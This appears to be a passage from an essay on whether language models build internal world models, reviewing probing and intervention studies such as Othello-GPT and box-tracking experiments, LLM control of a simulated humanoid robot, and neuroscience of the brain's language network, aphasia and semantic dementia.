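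A 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a causal but incomplete world model. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by holding that neuron at different values. But a reviewer's mood doesn't determine the next letter, so the network must have been using other information too.

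A world model can also be local, meaning it operates only for some inputs. A network might accurately track chess pieces but have no comparable model for furniture. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

### Reading a state and then changing it

To test whether a language model tracks the situation a text describes, researchers use texts about situations they already know. They run the model on each text, record its internal states and train a probe to predict the situation from those recordings. Then they test the probe on new texts. Andreas describes an experiment of this kind that used instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. The probe predicted what each beaker contained after the last instruction. With small language models from about 2019, its predictions were completely correct for roughly 76% of the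 beakers.

That is less impressive than it looks, because someone who assumed that no beaker ever changed would be right about 63% of them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging every probe by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best score that simple features of the input allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. If we take 63% as the floor for the beakers and 100% as the ceiling, the probe achieved (76 − 63) / (100 − 63), or about 35% of the possible improvement. Drożdż and Heilbron also cite later work that found most of the accuracy in the original study came from trivial cases.

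Sometimes a classifier that sees only the text does almost as well as a probe of the model's internal states. Researchers had reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal states with 94–98% accuracy. Garg found that a simple classifier scored 92–98% using only the words of the conversations, which were role-plays written to reveal these attributes. The chatbot may still represent its users, but the probes' scores aren't evidence that it does.

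A high score can also mislead for other reasons. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers prefer linear probes, which can only multiply the numbers in an internal state by fixed weights and add them up. Even if the model's internal state contains the answer, the model may never use it.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and a probe has learned to classify the dog in a story as outside when h₁ − h₂ is positive and indoors when it is negative. For the state (3, 1), the difference is 2, so the probe classifies the dog as outside. Researchers subtract 2 × (1, −1), which changes the state to (1, 3) and the difference to −2, so the probe now classifies the dog as indoors. They then let the network finish its calculation with the altered state. If the story continues as though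 the dog were indoors, the model was using that part of its internal state to generate the story. If nothing changes, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use, at least not in that form.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

This method is hard to apply to ordinary stories because nobody can list everything a story implies. The best-known experiment, from 2022 and 2023, used the board game Othello instead. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour, and every legal move flips at least one disc. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show a disc's current colour, which may have changed several times.

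Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one "word", such as "E3", from a vocabulary of 60. The model was never given the rules, a picture of the board, or the information that E3 is next to E4. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It couldn't have done this by memorising games, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

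The first linear probes were poor at telling whether a square was black, white or empty, while slightly more powerful probes were very good at it. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes did poorly because the model records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than its colour. These labels swap after every move.

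| Method | Categories | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the commonest colour for each square at each turn | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Garg's later check supports this revision. A baseline that knows which player placed each disc but ignores every flip gets about 80% of the squares right. The linear probe for black and white did worse than that, so its accuracy was no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between the same kind of baseline and perfect accuracy.

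Li and colleagues tested whether the model used its internal board by changing it. They chose a square, adjusted the model's internal state until the probe's output showed a different disc there, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so it is very unlikely that the model was recalling similar positions. Nanda and colleagues later reduced the average to 0.10 simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the internal state.

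Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board causally affects the moves it predicts, but the model doesn't always rely on it. From about halfway through a game, Othello-GPT sometimes finds the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. This happens more often towards the end, when few squares are empty and a simpler rule may be enough.

Other researchers have since found representations of the Othello board in different networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes work that found linear board representations even in single-layer transformers, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the test to several other language models.

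Othello-GPT matters for the perceptual account of language because it had no percepts, yet it developed an internal state that represented the board and on which its "words", the moves, depended. It did so because tracking the board helped it predict the next move. So a learner doesn't always need to sense a world before it can model one. But a list of moves completely determines an Othello board, whereas ordinary text, such as a paragraph about a garden, leaves out most details of its subject.

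### Places and dates

Language models trained on ordinary text also encode some facts about the real world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the coordinates of named places from the internal states of Llama-2, and found similar evidence for dates. These facts are general knowledge, such as where Lisbon is, rather than a record of a situation that changes as a story unfolds.

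The spelling of place names contains a lot of information about location. Using only short runs of letters in the names, Garg accounted for 61% of the variation in location for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The published probes still achieved 63–77% of the possible improvement over these baselines, so Llama-2's internal states contain much more information about location than the spelling does. The result didn't extend to New York City, where letters alone accounted for 33% of the variation. The published probes accounted for 22% with the smallest Llama-2 model and 36% with the largest. The probes may have been detecting the borough names and numbers that appear in the names of places there.

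Li and colleagues instead worry that a language model could have a map of the world without having learned it in their sense, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. Barenholtz's experiment with fixed word vectors partly supports this, although Llama-2's much better results suggest that the model adds something beyond those counts. But finding coordinates with a probe can't show whether the model uses them when someone asks for directions.

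### Looking up the answer when the question comes

Recent evidence suggests that language models often don't maintain an up-to-date representation of a situation as it changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. The models then had to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

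If a model updates its record of every box as it reads, a probe of its internal state at the end of the text should reveal where every object is. With CodeLlama, a 2023 model with 13 billion weights, the probe correctly located fewer than 30% of the objects, compared with about 12% by chance. Other probes, which only tested whether an object was in the box queried in the final sentence, were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. CodeLlama therefore seems to gather the relevant facts only when it reaches the query. Andreas gave a similar explanation of the beaker experiment, suggesting that the models mostly keep the latest information in the text about each object, along with its implications.

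Tang and colleagues also found that an instruction to remove an object leaves a kind of tag on the word for that object, which later makes the model less likely to name it. The tag that affects the answer doesn't specify a box, so the researchers predicted a mistake that nobody had tested for. Suppose Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. When asked about Box 3, CodeLlama left out the pill 56% of the time, and the larger Llama 3.1 left it out 27% of the time. Erasing the tag restored the pill to the answer in nearly three quarters of these cases.

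This is good evidence that a model can pass a test of tracking without tracking in the way people might assume. Larger models seem to have better methods, though. When someone removed a peach from one box and then put it in another, CodeLlama lost track of the peach 62% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 1% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning can also list the contents of each box as they go, so the running record would be in the text instead of the model's internal state.

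A model can also build a map and then fail to use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested this with grids in which each point had the name of a fruit. The model read a random walk of 48 to 80 steps across the grid, each to a neighbouring fruit. It then saw a few pairs of fruits two steps apart in a particular direction and had to complete another pair. Probes could recover which fruits were neighbours, so the model had built the map. But Lepori and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that models, including some commercial ones, did badly on this task.

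Matsutani and colleagues included up to 32 worked examples in the prompt, taken from other grids with the fruits in different places. The models' answers improved, but the map moved to a different part of the internal state without becoming more accurate. The researchers then erased the map and compared the damage with that from erasing something unrelated. Erasing the map did more harm when the model had seen the worked examples, which suggests that the examples had led the model to rely on the map. A model that meets the causal condition with worked examples in its prompt may therefore barely meet it without them.

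### Good directions from an impossible map

Accurate predictions can come from an incoherent world model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through a city. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, the models' predictions were nearly perfect, but their implicit maps of the city made no spatial sense.

Two taxis can reach the same street corner by different routes, and the same streets then lead away from it for both. A model with a coherent map would therefore predict the same possible next turns for both taxis. A model that had mostly learned which turns tend to follow which others might predict different ones, and still be right on nearly every ordinary journey. Its mistakes would matter if a closed street forced a taxi onto an unusual route.

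In 2025, Vafa and colleagues studied which assumptions guide a model when it learns a new task. They trained models on the paths of planets, and the models failed to recover Newton's mechanics. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict a planet's next position well, without any concept of force. But Newton's laws also apply to falling apples and tides, so a model that had learned them would have a great advantage in learning to solve other physics problems.

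These were specialised models, so the results are weak evidence about general-purpose models, which can state Newton's laws and calculate with them. The results are much stronger evidence that we can't infer a world model from good predictions alone. Othello-GPT may have done better because its training games were random. An error about a single disc could easily lead to an illegal move, whereas someone who drives only the usual routes can be wrong about much of a city without finding out.

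### Language models that control robots

General-purpose models can now act in a physical setting as well as describe one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Across ten tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

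These models aren't text-only, as *Robot-Use Agents* points out, so their success isn't evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. But it is relevant to LeCun's claim that such models can't cope with the physical world.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time it tried to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Yet no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. An abacus has a limited number of states, all easy to put into words, while a shirt can crumple in countless ways. LeCun would expect the failures with laundry, although poor finger control could also explain them.

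How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on the method of control. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. The controller then supplies some of the knowledge of how the body will move, and the language model can work with a less detailed representation of the room.

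Asking whether a language model has a world model therefore makes little sense without naming a subject and a task. The evidence so far suggests that any such world models are partial, local and tied to particular tasks. If words get their meaning from the states of a world model, a system's words could be well connected to those states when it discusses Othello but poorly connected when it discusses laundry.

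## The brain's language system and the systems that hold world knowledge

The language models that were best at controlling a robot left the details of movement to a separate controller. The human brain seems to divide its work similarly, with one set of areas for words and sentences and others for what the sentences are about.

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, call the brain areas that process words and sentences the language network. In most people it lies on the left side of the brain, in parts of the frontal lobe and along the side of the temporal lobe. Its tissue, if put together, would be about the size of a strawberry, according to *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, Quanta Magazine's interview with Evelina Fedorenko of MIT.

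The language network's exact position varies from person to person, so averaging many people's scans blurs it with neighbouring areas. Researchers therefore find it in each person separately, using a test called a localizer that takes a few minutes. The person lies in a brain scanner and reads sentences such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake", then strings of invented words such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. Comparing speech with the same speech played backwards picks out much the same areas.

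The language network responds to speech, writing and sign language, both when a person understands language and when they produce it. It responds little or not at all to music, arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code, faces or reasoning about what someone else is thinking.

The language network also responds more to "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves" than to a plain list of invented words, so it is sensitive to grammar even when the main words mean nothing. Every part of the network handles both word meanings and the way words combine. Links among words and links to meaning therefore seem to be closely connected in the brain, even if it makes sense to separate them in theory.

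However, the language network works only over stretches of eight to ten words at most. It responds as strongly to unconnected sentences as to a connected passage. Another set of areas, the default mode network, follows events over minutes. Its activity for an event such as going to a restaurant is as similar between a story and a film as between two stories. If a reader keeps track of a dog behind a shed for several pages, the default mode network is much more likely than the language network to be responsible.

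### Thinking with damaged language

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men did no better than chance at choosing the right picture for sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man". Yet they could handle the same kind of reversal in arithmetic, scoring 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 on subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. They also solved most problems like 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where working from left to right would give 24 instead of 6. Two of the men had trouble even with number words, so they were probably not doing the sums in words.

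*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment with S.A. and P.R., the two men who did best at reversed subtraction. They looked at drawings of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a police officer. In one task they judged whether the event was plausible, and in the other whether a sentence matched the drawing. Guessing would score 50% on either task.

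| Task | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy people of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the event plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does the sentence match? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

The men still knew who usually arrests whom, but they could hardly tell from a sentence who was arresting whom. In healthy people, the language network responded when they judged the drawings, though less than when they judged sentences. S.A. and P.R. could judge the drawings after losing most of the network, so its activity in healthy people can't be essential to the task.

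Reasoning about other minds can also survive in someone with severely impaired grammar. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (2006) describes one such patient, PH, who was almost perfect at working out what someone would wrongly believe. PH also passed a nonverbal test about what one person believes about another person's beliefs.

Baldo and colleagues dispute how much such cases prove. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, they point out that the patients in these case studies can still match single words to pictures. S.A. and P.R. got at least 60 out of 66 right, although they could name almost no pictures aloud. Baldo and colleagues think a better test would be people who can't match words to pictures and who probably also have disordered inner speech. Their own patients of this kind reasoned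 poorly. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes one of their experiments, in which people with aphasia had particular trouble with visual puzzles that required working out relations between patterns. On the same set of puzzles, S.A. and P.R. scored 36 and 34 out of 36.

A large stroke often also damages areas next to the language network, and that damage may be what impairs reasoning in people with severe aphasia. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore give more weight to patients who lose either language or reasoning and keep the other. That seems right. These cases show that adults can think without much grammar, but they are weaker evidence that adults can think without any words.

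### When concepts decay

In semantic dementia, a disease that damages the front of the temporal lobes, people lose concepts but still speak fluently, using words such as "thing" as substitutes. They also fail tests that involve no words, so *Frontotemporal Dementias* attributes the disease to a breakdown in concepts rather than a specific problem with language. According to *Volumetric analysis of hippocampal subregions and subfields*, patients may fail to recognise faces, voices, everyday sounds, melodies, smells and tastes. Reilly and Peelle report in *Effects of Semantic Impairment on Language Processing in Semantic Dementia* that frontal areas stay relatively intact for much of the illness. This may help keep speech fluent.

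Patients who lose knowledge of the world lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. The neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described this pattern in three patients in 1975, according to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) asked 19 patients to draw things from their names. Rare and distinctive features, such as a camel's hump, disappeared from the drawings first, and the patients added more typical features. Blind people who attributed fur to hippos made a similar mistake, perhaps because they too were filling in a missing detail from what they knew about the general kind of animal.

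The perceptual account explains much of this. If "camel" gets its meaning from something that also helps people recognise camels, the word should lose its meaning as that something decays. But what decays isn't specific to any one sense. In the influential hub-and-spokes model, sensory and motor areas hold the details of a concept, and a hub in the front of the temporal lobe connects them. Anand and colleagues note that other theories have no hub. Xie and Alanwar favour the hub and think words attach there, which would make the link between "camel" and the sight of a camel indirect.

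### Shallow meaning and its export

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, propose that the brain's language network produces a shallow understanding. It recognises words, combines them and builds an approximate meaning from what the person has learned about how people use language. This may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist. Deep understanding, they argue, requires "exportation", in which information leaves the network and reaches systems that model minds, objects and places, or that hold memories and perceptual and motor representations.

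The shallow meaning isn't tied to exact words, since the network represents paraphrases and translations of a sentence in similar ways. But the network responds as strongly to Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". Casto and colleagues take this to mean that it doesn't check sentences against knowledge of the world. They think this is useful, because people must be able to understand surprising claims, such as that owls don't have eyeballs.

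Although the two sentences make the network about equally active, it could still represent them differently, including in whether they make sense. The results from S.A. and P.R. are therefore better evidence that knowledge of what is plausible lies mostly outside the network.

The best evidence for exportation comes from research on how people think about other minds. An area near the back of the right temporal lobe responds when people read about someone's beliefs, even if they aren't asked about the passage. It also responds to silent films that require thinking about what a character believes. The evidence about objects is weaker. Areas involved in predicting how objects behave respond more when people solve word problems about physical situations than about social ones, but solving a problem may involve thinking that simply reading does not. The evidence about places is preliminary.

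Nobody knows whether the brain's face area responds when someone reads a detailed description of a face in a novel. Casto and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people understood descriptions of motion without activating the visual areas that process motion. So at least some understanding seems possible without activity in the matching perceptual areas.

They propose three conditions for a convincing test. The area should have one known function, so that its activity is clear to interpret. Researchers should locate it in each person, using a localizer specific to that area. It should respond to language above its resting level, ideally about as strongly as it responds to non-linguistic stimuli. For instance, a scene area that responds to the shape of a room should also respond to a vivid description of one. A different scene area should respond to an account of someone getting their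 bearings after leaving an underground station.

Such tests could show whether these areas respond to language, but not whether a reader has understood deeply. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour. So if someone explained a passage well while only their language network was active, a defender of the hypothesis could always say that the person's understanding was shallow.

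### A set of pointers

Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that the language network is like "a set of pointers" to where the brain keeps different kinds of meaning. In computing, a pointer holds the address of some data, not the data itself. When a listener hears "dog", the network would lead to what the listener knows about dogs. A speaker goes the other way, from a thought to a sequence of words.

This description is close to the idea that people learn a mapping between a world model and words. The language network stores the mapping, and most of the content is stored elsewhere in the brain. The pointers lead to knowledge of beliefs and places as well as to percepts, so the description fits better with the view that words connect to states of a world model than with the view that they connect only to percepts. Because it describes adult brains, it can't establish whether people had the knowledge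 before they had the pointers.

The language network represents paraphrases similarly, and researchers can partly predict its responses to sentences from the internal states of vision models. Pure pointers would not explain these findings, because an address doesn't have to resemble what is stored there. The pointers may be more like a library's shelf numbers, which are similar for books on similar subjects. Fedorenko also compares the network to early language models, which learned how words relate to one another.

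### Meaning elsewhere in the cortex

Some neuroscientists think that almost the whole brain processes language. Vectors from language models can predict brain responses to a spoken story across much of the cortex, and one group argues that separate language regions are an artefact of averaging across people. This objection is weak against Fedorenko's work, because the localizer finds the network in each person separately. Casto and colleagues also expect widespread activity, because exportation would send information to many areas. Those areas, unlike the language network, also respond strongly to pictures or other nonverbal input.

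Words and percepts may connect at a particular place in the brain. Xie and Alanwar describe research that mapped which categories activated which parts of the cortex, once with silent films and once with spoken stories. The two maps lined up category by category along the edge of the visual cortex.

Theories like Barsalou's perceptual symbols predict that understanding a word will reactivate the brain systems used to perceive or do what it describes. In a 2004 experiment, people silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated parts of the motor cortex that overlapped with or lay next to the parts that move the mouth, arm and leg. In later studies, some effects of this kind have depended strongly on the task or context, and others have failed to replicate. Many of the studies averaged data across people's brains, so they can't always distinguish a motor area from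 its neighbours.

Even a reliable motor response to "kick" wouldn't show that people need their motor cortex to understand the word. The language network responds to drawings of events, but S.A. and P.R. could understand the drawings without most of that network. Motor activity could likewise be a consequence of understanding a word.

### What words do to perception and concepts

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that language can shape thought even if the two rely on separate brain networks.

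In studies, deaf children who had not been exposed to a conventional sign language had difficulty reasoning about space and about other people's beliefs. Adults with aphasia usually keep the ability to reason about beliefs, so language may help people develop this ability without being necessary for using it later. The case study of PH also leaves this possibility open.

Other abilities may need language even in adults. People with aphasia can have trouble noticing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, which requires ignoring everything else about them. In experiments that vary only whether categories have names, people learn the named categories more easily. Adults who never learned number words struggle with exact quantities, even if they live in a society that uses numbers.

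Lupyan and colleagues conclude that a vocabulary gives each learner thousands of categories that would be hard to invent alone. This seriously challenges the idea that a learner builds a world model and then labels its states. Two-month-olds have visual categories, so the idea may be right for concepts like "dog", but it is much less plausible for concepts like "seventeen".

Words may also affect the perceptual side of the mapping. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). In an experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, Russian speakers could tell two blues apart faster when the blues had different names. The advantage disappeared when the speakers also had to do a verbal task, but not when they had to do a spatial one.

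This suggests that the names were helping during the task. If knowing the words had permanently changed how the speakers saw blue, keeping their verbal system busy should have made less difference. The names may have made the blues look more different, or only helped the speakers decide faster that the shades were different. A faster decision less easily explains another experiment, in which researchers used flashing patterns to keep people from noticing a picture. Hearing the name of the pictured object could make it visible.

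Not all the evidence on colour names has held up. An early experiment found that colour categories had a stronger effect on the right side of the visual field, which sends signals to the left half of the brain, where most people process language. Ten later versions of the experiment with 230 people found category effects on both sides and no difference between them. Another study found no effect at the boundary between green and blue. The Russian result doesn't depend on the side of the visual field, but it would be more convincing if the related findings were more consistent.

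If learning names for two blues can sharpen the difference a learner sees between them, words can change perception. Perception would then guide which words a child learns, and those words would in turn affect which differences the child notices.

### Sentences as programs

Engineers can build a language system and a world model as separate parts. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) use a language model to translate sentences into a probabilistic programming language, in which a program describes possible situations and how likely each one is. A separate procedure then runs the program and computes what follows. They based the design partly on evidence that the brain has a separate language network.

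One of their subjects is tug-of-war. In a simplified version, Ann and Ben are each equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong player always beats a weak one, and equally strong players each have an even chance of winning. The language model translates "Ann beat Ben" into an instruction to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the paint shop example.

| Ann | Ben | Probability before | Chance that Ann wins | Probability after |
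|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The probability that Ann is strong has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. If someone now asks whether Ann will beat Carl, about whom nothing is known, the language model translates the question into a query, and the program calculates her probability of winning as 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.63. The language model doesn't have to calculate this, and as long as it translates the question correctly, the answer stays consistent however the question is worded.

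Wong and colleagues apply the same method to family trees, objects on a table and people's plans, using physics simulators and planning programs where necessary. Their examples are small and meant to illustrate the idea, so they don't show that the method would work for everyday conversation. Someone also has to supply a suitable world model. The translator is a language model trained on text and code, and may already contain some of the knowledge that the design assigns to the world model.

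A model may develop separate parts without anyone designing them. Casto and colleagues cite research in which models trained only on text developed specialised components for language and for other kinds of thinking.

In Wong and colleagues' system, sentences can also add new concepts to a world model or define a new model. For example, someone can explain the rules of an unfamiliar game to build a model that later sentences update. People also learn games by having the rules explained to them, so at least some parts of a person's world model come from words.
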